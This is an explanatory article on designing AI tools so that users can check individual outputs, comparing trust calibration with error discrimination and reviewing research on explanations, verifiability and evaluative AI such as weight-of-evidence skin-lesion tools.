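# Supporting users' own verification of AI outputs instead of targeting their trust

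## How does supporting verification differ from targeting trust?

Verification support is any design that helps a user determine more easily or more accurately whether a particular output of an AI system is correct. The output might be a diagnosis, a piece of code or an answer to a legal question, and the user must decide whether to accept it. Much of the research on that decision has focused on how to raise the user's trust in the system or match it to the system's quality. Helping users check an output is a different aim, although one interface can serve both, and the difference affects how many of their decisions are correct.

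### Trust and reliance

The terms "trust" and "reliance" come largely from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the user's behaviour towards an output, above all whether they accept it. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or think the effort outweighs the benefit.

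People can rely on automation too much or too little. As examples of too much reliance, Lee and See cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the aircraft, and the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of too little is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. For systems that give recommendations, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the usual definitions, under which over-reliance is accepting an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.

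Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See add two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, so a user with poor resolution trusts a good system and a bad one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its condition at a particular moment. Their advice to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

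### The two objectives

Let *r* be the system's reliability, the share of its outputs that are correct, and let *T* be the user's trust on the same 0-to-1 scale. The crudest trust target is to maximise *T*. A calibrated target is to bring trust close to reliability, for instance by minimising (*T* − *r*)². Researchers can also replace *T* with the acceptance rate *A*, the share of outputs the user accepts, because they can observe acceptance directly.

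Verification support instead aims to increase error discrimination (*D*), which is the share of correct outputs a user accepts minus the share of wrong outputs they accept. *D* is 0 for a user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often and 1 for a user who accepts every right answer and no wrong one. It depends almost entirely on which outputs are wrong, which has no effect on (*T* − *r*)².

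Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and whenever the user rejects its answer, they have a 60% chance of finding the right one.

| How the user decides | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Rejected cases solved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 12 | 76 |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong outputs | 72 | 8 | 12 | 84 |
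| Accepts exactly the correct outputs | 80 | 0 | 12 | 92 |

The random accepter and the user who accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong outputs both accept 80 cases, so a measure of reliance that counts acceptances can't distinguish them, even though the second user makes eight more correct decisions. Measuring trust as an attitude wouldn't distinguish them either, because every user in the table could correctly believe that the AI is right 80% of the time. The random accepter even matches acceptance to reliability, as a naive trust target requires, yet makes fewer correct decisions than someone who accepts everything without looking.

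A little algebra shows where the eight decisions come from. With *h* for the user's success rate on rejected cases, the share of correct decisions is

*h* + (*r* − *h*)*A* + *r*(1 − *r*)*D*

The middle term depends on how much the user accepts, and the last on whether they accept the right things. The total is 0.60 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.76 for the user who accepts at random, and 0.60 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.84 for the discriminating user, whose *D* is 0.5. At an acceptance rate of 80%, checking gives better results than accepting everything only if *D* is above 0.25, and worse results if *D* is below that.

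The formula also gives a reason not to treat *D* as the only goal. A user who accepts half of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones also has a *D* of 0.5, but accepts only 40 outputs and gets 76 cases right. The example also assumes, optimistically, that people do equally well on every case they reject. A system's errors may fall on cases that are hard for people too. If the discriminating user solved 70% of the rejected cases where the AI had been right and only 30% of those where it had been wrong, the total would drop from 84 to about 81, because the user would more often reject a wrong output without finding the right answer.

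*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the same split. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. Reliance loss is the payoff people forgo by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the payoff they forgo by following it in the wrong cases, measured against an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as they do. The framework counts only cases in which the person and the AI disagree, since "following" means nothing when they agree.

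They built this framework because the usual definitions of reliance lead to a contradiction. The random accepter, for example, scores 76, below the 80 that the AI gets alone, which suggests that this user should rely on the AI more. Yet 16 of the user's 24 mistakes come from accepting wrong outputs, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. A user who cannot tell good outputs from bad should rely on the AI more, but if someone can help them tell the difference, whether to rely more or less mostly stops mattering.

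Some measures assess individual cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes one from Schemmer and colleagues, who record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice. They then count how often people switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice and, separately, how often people keep a right first answer despite wrong advice. A user who always follows the advice scores perfectly on the first count and zero on the second. This method requires the experimenter to know the correct answers, whereas counting acceptances does not.

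### Bias and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell signal from noise, explains how two such different users can have the same acceptance rate. In this model, each output gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs tend to give a better impression than wrong ones, but the bell curves of impressions for the two groups overlap. The distance between the curves' peaks, in standard deviations, is the user's sensitivity, *d′*. The user accepts outputs whose impression is above some cut-off, and the position of that cut-off is the criterion, *c*, a measure of bias. If *H* is the share of correct outputs accepted, *F* is the share of wrong outputs accepted, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

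For the random accepter, *d′* is 0 and *c* is about −0.84, a strong lean towards acceptance. For the discriminating user, *d′* is about 1.53 and *c* is about −0.51. Both pairs of values produce 80 acceptances, so the acceptance count alone cannot determine *d′* and *c*. Telling users that the system is better or worse than they thought moves the cut-off but leaves the curves where they were. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that oversee by accepting or rejecting recommendations. It likewise argues that an accuracy score can change either because the overseer separates flawed work from sound work better or because it rejects more readily, and that these causes call for opposite design choices.

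*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words full of misleading cues. Some worked alone, some got an AI recommendation with or without further material, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The AI material was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but response bias did. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before declaring a theme present than people working alone, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the scale of the criterion *c*. Those who got evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone. The shift concerns the standard people applied to finding themes, and only indirectly their readiness to accept the AI's word, but an accuracy score would have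 missed it.

### O'Neill on well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related argument about people and institutions well before today's AI chatbots. Opinion polls measure how much the public trusts doctors, journalists or politicians, and governments had treated low figures as a problem to fix. But people benefit from trusting someone only if that person deserves it. Bernard Madoff's clients, for example, trusted him a great deal, and he defrauded them. O'Neill writes in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She proposes instead that people aim to trust only those who are trustworthy.

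That aim needs evidence that people can trace to a source and test. Without it, publishing more information does not help. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, argued that "Well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." Her lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), gives the example of medical consent forms so complex that patients sign without understanding them. The doctors may be trustworthy, but patients cannot judge that from the form. She also separates attitudes, which are uniform responses to a whole type of person or institution, from judgements, which differentiate cases. This distinction is close to the one between *A* and *D*.

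Her argument is philosophical, and she does not claim that checking can replace trust altogether. She says we do not need trust where we have proof, but guarantees are always incomplete and at some point we just have to trust. A reader who checks an AI's claim against a journal article, for example, is trusting the journal.

There is some evidence that people who trust automation more do not necessarily check it less. Lee and See report a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people with a high general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for people with a low tendency. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable correlation between how much they said they trusted the chatbot and how often they said they double-checked it (*r* = .01, with a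 95% interval from −.15 to .17). Each measure was one self-reported item and most respondents were young students, so the survey could easily have missed a weak correlation. Still, its result makes it risky to infer checking habits from a trust score. Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours, balanced layouts and a formal photograph of the author all increased it, and a designer rewarded for trust alone has every reason to use them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it.

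Several designs try to give users evidence they can assess. Miller (2023) proposed evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. It presents evidence for and against the options a person is considering, without necessarily recommending one. Contestability means that a user can challenge an output or its grounds, and that a justified challenge changes the result. Evidence-first presentation shows the sources or data before, or instead of, the system's answer and its reasons.

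But a rise in *D* does not prove that anyone has checked anything. If a system attaches an accurate confidence score to each answer, a user can discriminate well by accepting the high scores and rejecting the low ones, without examining a single output. Lee and See's resolution and specificity have the same limitation when applied to individual answers. A user can calibrate their trust very finely and still be exposed to the score's errors.

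### When a trust target is the better aim

Much AI use involves small, repeated outputs that nobody will check individually, such as a spam filter's verdict, a suggested route, or the next word in a text message. Lee and See's case for trust starts from situations like these. They argue that trust replaces supervision when direct observation is impractical, and guides reliance when people can't fully understand the system. They would give automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions.

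When the system is good, raising users' trust can improve their decisions more than helping them check its outputs. Perfect checking can add at most (1 − *r*)*h* to what a user gets by accepting everything. That is 12 cases in 100 when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only 1.2 when it is right 98% of the time. A user who distrusts the 98% system and accepts half its outputs at random makes about 79 correct decisions in 100. Persuading them of the system's true accuracy, so that they accept everything, raises that to 98. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a signal-detection model of advice-taking and reaches the compatible result that a lean towards acceptance improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate.

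Checking also takes time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who had the evidence tools but no recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who only got a recommendation, with no significant difference in accuracy. At 20 extra seconds a case, even perfect checking of the 98% system would take over half an hour to produce roughly one more correct decision. That would not be worthwhile for film recommendations, but it may be for drug doses.

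The case for trust targets is strongest where errors do little harm and reliability is stable across the cases a user meets. It weakens if the wrong 2% all fall on one kind of question, because the average is then almost useless to someone asking that kind of question. Knowing *r* also requires someone to have checked a sample of outputs, even if the user never does. Miller sets a similar limit on the alternative, recommending evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the outcome and has time to explore the options.

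## When does an explanation let someone check an answer?

Designers often add explanations to help people make better use of an AI's recommendations. A loan model might list the debts and income that weighed most in its decision, and a chatbot might write out its reasoning. Many researchers have tested whether explanations produce complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and most have found that they don't. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which usually doesn't show whether the answer is right.

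They limit this claim to decisions about single cases. An explanation that doesn't help a doctor with one patient may still help a developer debug the model.

### Certificates and mazes

Their main example is a maze. An AI predicts whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and a person decides whether to accept its answer. Without an explanation, the person can either solve the maze, which makes the AI unnecessary, or accept the answer without checking it. But if the AI highlights a path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. They then only need to solve the mazes where it does. Together, the person and the AI can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person on average.

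Fok and Weld compare the path through a maze to a certificate, which is something supplied with an answer that makes checking it much easier than finding it. The idea comes from computer science, where NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a quick way to solve them. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take an exponentially long search, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each link once. The comparison is loose, because an ordinary maze is far easier for a computer than the colouring problem. It only requires that people find tracing a path much easier than finding one.

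Checking the AI's path can prove that the maze has a solution, but not that it has none. If the path is illegal, there may still be a legal one that the AI missed. If the AI answers "no", it has no path to show, but it could instead point to an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit, which would prove that there is no way through. What a person can verify therefore depends on the AI's answer as well as the task.

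Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. If the AI names one and draws a path to it, the person can confirm that the path is legal and count its steps, but learns nothing about the other two exits. They predict that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, and that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. They didn't test either prediction, and the second holds only if the person can see, or is willing to trust, that each path is the shortest to its exit. Tracing a 40-step path shows that an exit is at most 40 steps away, but the AI may have missed a shorter route.

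An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let someone check the whole answer. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the path to a maze's exit may still save enough effort to help. Their example draws on maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who studied how the effort of checking affects over-reliance.

### When highlighted text is enough

The same kind of explanation can let someone check the answer to one question but not to another. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights an encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace. Anyone who trusts the encyclopedia can confirm the answer from that sentence alone.

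Suppose the AI has to judge whether a film review is positive. The review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible, and the AI wrongly answers "positive". Highlighting the praise makes that answer look reasonable, because the reviewer did write those words. But the rest of the review can outweigh any highlighted phrase, so the person has to read all of it to check the answer.

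Fok and Weld call an error "plausible but wrong" when the AI gives a credible reason for a bad answer, so the explanation doesn't make anyone suspicious. A 2023 fact-checking study includes the same exception in its title, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Explanations sometimes expose an obvious flaw. If an explanation shows that a lung cancer model based its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

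But the AI can also be right for the wrong reason. The patient may have cancer even though the model relied on the wrong part of the scan, so a doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the bad explanation may be making a mistake. To avoid that mistake, the doctor has to diagnose the patient from scratch, so the explanation hasn't saved any time.

The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis found in 1986 that a group needs only one member with the right answer to a mathematical problem, as long as that member can demonstrate it to the others. The others don't have to be able to solve the problem themselves, but they must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Fok and Weld apply the same condition to AI. A highlighted path doesn't help someone check an answer if they don't know what counts as a legal path, and neither does an algebraic proof if they can't follow algebra.

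### Faithfulness

Much research on explanations has aimed at faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the answer. Fok and Weld argue that verifiability matters more for a single decision. A highlighted path through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, however the AI found it. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification can still be good. Conversely, the full list of weights in a large linear model is a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to check a prediction.

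They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good at. Faithfulness also matters more when the check is incomplete. If someone checks three steps of a ten-step argument and trusts the other seven, they have more reason to care whether the AI actually relied on those steps.

### Two ways to grade reliance

Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of over-reliance and under-reliance, which they call outcome-graded because it depends on whether the recommendation turned out to be correct. Nobody can apply this definition until they know the outcome, and under it a sensible choice can count as a mistake. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the AI's answer when unsure. Yet if that answer is wrong, accepting it counts as over-reliance. Identical choices can also be graded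 differently, as when two loan applicants have the same details and get the same prediction, but one defaults and the other repays.

They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when people follow whichever party they can expect to do better, given what they know at the time. If they know only the AI's overall record, their best policy is always to follow the same party, which can't produce complementary performance. Knowing more about the case can help them decide when to switch. An experienced photographer, for instance, overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because the camera tends to set it wrong there.

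Another of their examples shows that good outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee good results. Avery and Blake are sorting images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right, so they accept its correct answers and classify the other images themselves. Their expected accuracies are

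Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Avery and Blake both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance and an error discrimination *D* of 1, yet their results are 27 points apart. Perfect checking improves on working alone by only two points for Avery and five for Blake, and by nothing if the AI is right only on images they would have classified correctly anyway.

Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should judge a human-AI team by its overall performance. That seems right for comparing whole systems, but neither performance nor strategy-graded reliance measures verification. A person who always accepts the 99.999% accurate system's answers without checking them still has excellent strategy-graded reliance.

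### The studies behind the theory

To support their theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from 25 papers by whether the explanation let the person check the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation allows verification | Complementary performance | Results | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Among others, predicting reoffending, income and prices; detecting fraud and fake reviews; treating sepsis; classifying images |
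| No | Ambiguous | 3 | Sentiment classification, logical reasoning, image classification |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, two sets of multiple-choice questions |

Fok and Weld mark three results as ambiguous because the teams also beat both members when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Two of these results come from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an earlier study that Fok and Weld co-authored. Its participants worked with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* later found a similar pattern with an AI that was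 right 58% of the time. Participants' final answers were significantly more accurate than the AI's with every type of explanation tested, and with no explanation. So a team beating both its members isn't enough to show that the explanation helped.

The table's perfect fit with the theory calls for caution, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Some of their decisions are debatable. Parrish et al. and Bowman et al. both gave people written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish et al.'s experiment failed and Bowman et al.'s succeeded, and the table lists only the latter as allowing verification. Its rationales were interactive, which may justify the distinction, but someone who didn't know the results might have put both experiments in the same class. The table also lists rationales for logical reasoning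 problems as not allowing verification, although these problems seem close to the mathematical puzzles that the theory treats as easy to verify. With only five successes, reclassifying one or two results would noticeably weaken the pattern.

### An objection from decision theory

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the theory directly. They measure an explanation by how much it improves the expected payoff of a decision, and begin with an ideal reasoner who sees every detail of the case that the AI used, along with its recommendation. An explanation computed from those details and that recommendation contains no new information, so it cannot improve this reasoner's decisions. In symbols, if *R* is the best achievable expected payoff, *X* the details of the case, *Ŷ* the recommendation and *Z* the explanation, then

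*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

Explanations of this kind can therefore help only because people are not ideal reasoners. Hullman's blog post about the paper, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, describes two ways they can help. An explanation may directly indicate what is true, for example by giving the probability that the prediction is correct, or it may help people get information from the case that they would otherwise have missed. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that verifiability covers only the first way, so an explanation can be useful without being verifiable.

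This objection seems to use a narrower sense of "verify" than Fok and Weld intended. Their best example of a verifiable explanation is a highlighted path through a maze, which proves nothing until someone compares it with the maze's walls. The path is useful because it helps people use information they could already see. The objection does work against the claim that explanations help *only* through verification. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable can lead a person to rely on their own knowledge and decide better, even though the warning doesn't verify any particular answer.

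Fok and Weld's evidence is less decisive than their argument. One experiment they list as a failure, by Lai and Tan, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed it and found that highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words, which gives no information about whether a review is fake, raised it by 7. Much of the gain may have come from people following the AI more often, which helps when the AI is much better than they are. Fok and Weld had already given this as a reason to discount such improvements.

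The reanalysis also covered the sentiment task from Bansal and colleagues, where explanations changed accuracy by at most two points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that those explanations gave people almost no useful information beyond what their own judgements already reflected. This makes the table's negative results weaker evidence for the theory, since some of those experiments may have found no benefit because no explanation could have added much.

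### Meta-analyses and newer experiments

The theory implies that most explanations should add little to an AI's recommendation, and this part has held up. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. Among 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI support alone. Excluding studies at high risk of bias reduced this to 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that listed influential features, showed similar cases or described changes that would reverse the prediction. The theory would predict this, because the same format can allow verification in one task and not in another. But Haag didn't classify studies by verifiability, so the meta-analysis can't show whether verifiable explanations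 do better.

Experiments in which people judge language models' answers test that more directly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against reference documents. They did this about as well with passages that a keyword search had pulled from the document as with the full text, and they were faster. They were also fast with a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. The passages work like the sentence about Einstein's birthplace, whereas the explanation is another AI judgement that someone would have to check.

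Explanations that look like evidence can also mislead. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link the steps of a model's reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights cut the time people spent judging answers by nearly 25%, but made them more inclined to accept any answer. People did worse on the wrong answers, judging only about 55% of them correctly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, according to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies, which fits the idea that explanations help when they expose a flaw people can see for themselves.

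Mathematics should be a favourable case for the theory, since people can check a solution step by step. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether answers to competition-style problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, far too small to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. These students had passed a mathematics test and could already judge most answers unaided. Language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. A written solution seems to help readers check an answer mainly when they would struggle to solve the problem themselves.

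An explanation's layout matters too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) converted written reasoning into interactive displays and tested them with 125 participants. People found errors 85.6% of the time with an interactive graph and 73.5% of the time with ordinary text. This supports Fok and Weld's view that presentation affects how easily people can verify an answer, although the difference could partly be due to people reporting errors more readily, whether or not there was one. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting justifications in a different style didn't help reviewers catch errors, but the reviewers in that test were language models, which may not benefit from a layout that helps a person follow an argument.

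More structured explanations aren't always easier to check, even when people prefer them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and participants trusted them highly but were less willing to check them. A designer who chose the format that users said was most helpful would probably have picked one that made errors harder to find.

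## How does evaluative AI work, and does it improve decisions?

Evaluative AI gives people evidence for and against each option and lets them decide, whereas the explanations in the previous section all support an answer the AI has already given.

Miller illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what you should do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, tells you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although most AI decision tools work like Bluster.

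### The psychology behind the proposal

Miller's case rests partly on abductive reasoning, the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of how people explain surprising observations. A person notices something they can't explain, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on one. They may reconsider if new evidence turns up.

Miller also draws on the Data/Frame theory, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed from studies of expert decision makers. A frame is a person's working idea of what is going on. It guides which data they look for, and they adjust it in response to what they find. In this theory, experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few likely frames and then test these one at a time. Good experts look for evidence against a frame as well as for it. He cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which those who fixated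 on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

A recommendation with an explanation fits this process badly, because it offers one frame and only the data that support it. It also gives the person a second problem to solve. A doctor trying to find the cause of a patient's symptoms must also work out why the AI recommended its diagnosis and whether its reasoning is sound. Evaluative AI should let her concentrate on the symptoms.

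In slides for a later talk, Miller summed up the idea as "decision support = verification". But here the doctor verifies her own hypothesis rather than the AI's recommendation. If the AI recommends nothing, she has nothing to accept or reject, so researchers can't measure over-reliance or error discrimination in the usual way.

### A tool for diagnosing skin lesions

Miller sketches a tool that helps a doctor choose between seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. It highlights three likely ones, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, and the doctor clicks on basal cell carcinoma. The tool then lists the lesion's location on the patient's back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can look up the evidence on melanoma in the same way, then combine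 all this evidence with what she knows.

The AI still selects which three diagnoses to highlight, and a doctor may never look at the evidence for the other four. Miller suggests an alternative in which the doctor first picks a diagnosis without the tool narrowing the options, and the tool intervenes only if it disagrees strongly enough.

He limits this kind of tool to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. He thinks recommendations may be best when an organisation has to make decisions at scale, and that Bluster can be useful when time is short. He also doubts that people will always engage with the tool, because weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer, and people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He expects experiments to show people choosing less work and getting worse results, as he says happened with cognitive forcing,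 where designers make people think before they see the AI's answer.

### Weight of evidence

A working tool needs some way to calculate how strongly each fact supports each option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used weight of evidence, a measure that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x* of the case, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = ln [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

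The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 20% of other lesions do, and that 10% of the carcinomas itch compared with 40% of other lesions. For a lesion that bleeds and itches, the weights are

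| Feature | Probability if carcinoma | Probability if not | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds | 0.6 | 0.2 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Itches | 0.1 | 0.4 | ln 0.25 = −1.39 |
| Total | | | −0.29 |

To get a probability, the doctor adds the total to the logarithm of the prior odds, which are the odds of carcinoma before she considers these features. If she thought carcinoma was as likely as not, the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The new odds are then *e*^−0.29, or 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75 = 0.43.

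Adding the weights is valid only if the features are independent, both among carcinomas and among other lesions. Suppose scarring had the same probabilities as bleeding, and the two always occurred together. A doctor who added both weights would count the same evidence twice and get a probability of 90% instead of the correct 75%.

The example also shows that hiding a recommendation doesn't fully remove it. Anyone who adds up the evidence will find that the model gives carcinoma a probability slightly below 50%. Le and colleagues give the general rule that if all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the largest total. With three or more hypotheses, the rule is only approximate, because features that are independent within each class usually aren't independent once the other classes are pooled. A person who only adds up the weights is following the model,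 much as if it had made a recommendation.

A person can do better than the model by weighting the evidence differently. Le and colleagues let her do this by multiplying each weight by a number that reflects how important she thinks the feature is. In their example, a clinician ignores dense hair in an image of a skin lesion, which is the same as multiplying its weight by zero. Similarly, a doctor who knows that her patient's itch comes from an insect bite can drop the itch from the total. This leaves a total weight of 1.10 and raises the probability of carcinoma from 43% to 75%. She couldn't have made this correction if the AI had only told her that carcinoma was unlikely.

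The doctor can't check everything, though. She can see for herself that the lesion bleeds, but the claim that bleeding is three times as common in carcinomas comes from the model's training data. She can check the facts of the case and correct for information the model lacks, but she has to trust the weights, so weight of evidence isn't a certificate in the way that the highlighted path through a maze is.

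*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working version of the skin-lesion tool. A user uploads an image, chooses one of seven diagnoses, and sees which features of the image count for and against it. Using weight of evidence caused little or no loss of accuracy. With the best of three image-recognition networks, the average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 80.6 for one version of the tool and 80.3 for the original network. But that version finds its own features and numbers them instead of naming them, so a doctor might see that "Feature 3" supports melanoma and have to work out what it means from an outline on the image and five similar examples. The other version uses named features, such as "regular pigmentation". The tests measured the models' accuracy, not whether doctors diagnose better with the tool.

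Researchers could also build evaluative AI on something other than weights. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) advocates formal models of argument.

### The first experiment

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le and colleagues tested the idea on house prices. They recruited 302 people online and showed each person 12 houses, described by six features such as age, location and quality of construction. For each house, participants divided 100 points among low, medium and high prices according to how likely they judged each to be.

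One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which price the evidence referred to. The third group got evaluative AI, which showed the evidence for and against each of the three prices but no prediction. The last two groups had no prediction to accept or reject, so Le and colleagues measured their reliance by whether they chose the same price as the model.

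| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Error discrimination (*D*) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.08 | 0.290 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.05 | 0.295 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.22 | 0.267 |

Le and colleagues didn't report *D*, but it can be calculated from the two reliance rates. Just hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by about 20 points. However, the second group also disagreed with more of the correct predictions, so they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Only the group that saw evidence on all three prices did better at this. All three groups took about 18 minutes on average.

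The Brier score measures how far people's confidence was from the truth, and lower is better. For each house, Le and colleagues took the probability a person gave to their chosen price, subtracted 1 if they were right or 0 if they were wrong, and squared the result. The evaluative group scored significantly better than the other two groups. However, someone can improve this score by being less confident in wrong answers, without getting more answers right. All three groups did worse than 0.25, the score a person would get by giving 50% to their chosen price every time.

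In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those with evaluative AI mentioned the evidence more than the other groups did for 10 of the 12 houses. They also noticed when the evidence for two prices was about equally strong, and some said they were unsure. This awareness may account for part of the better Brier score.

For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. All the participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. It is a serious problem for using evaluative AI to catch errors, because the evidence comes from the same model that made the mistake. When the model is wrong about a house, its evidence may also be one-sided, which gives users no reason to doubt it.

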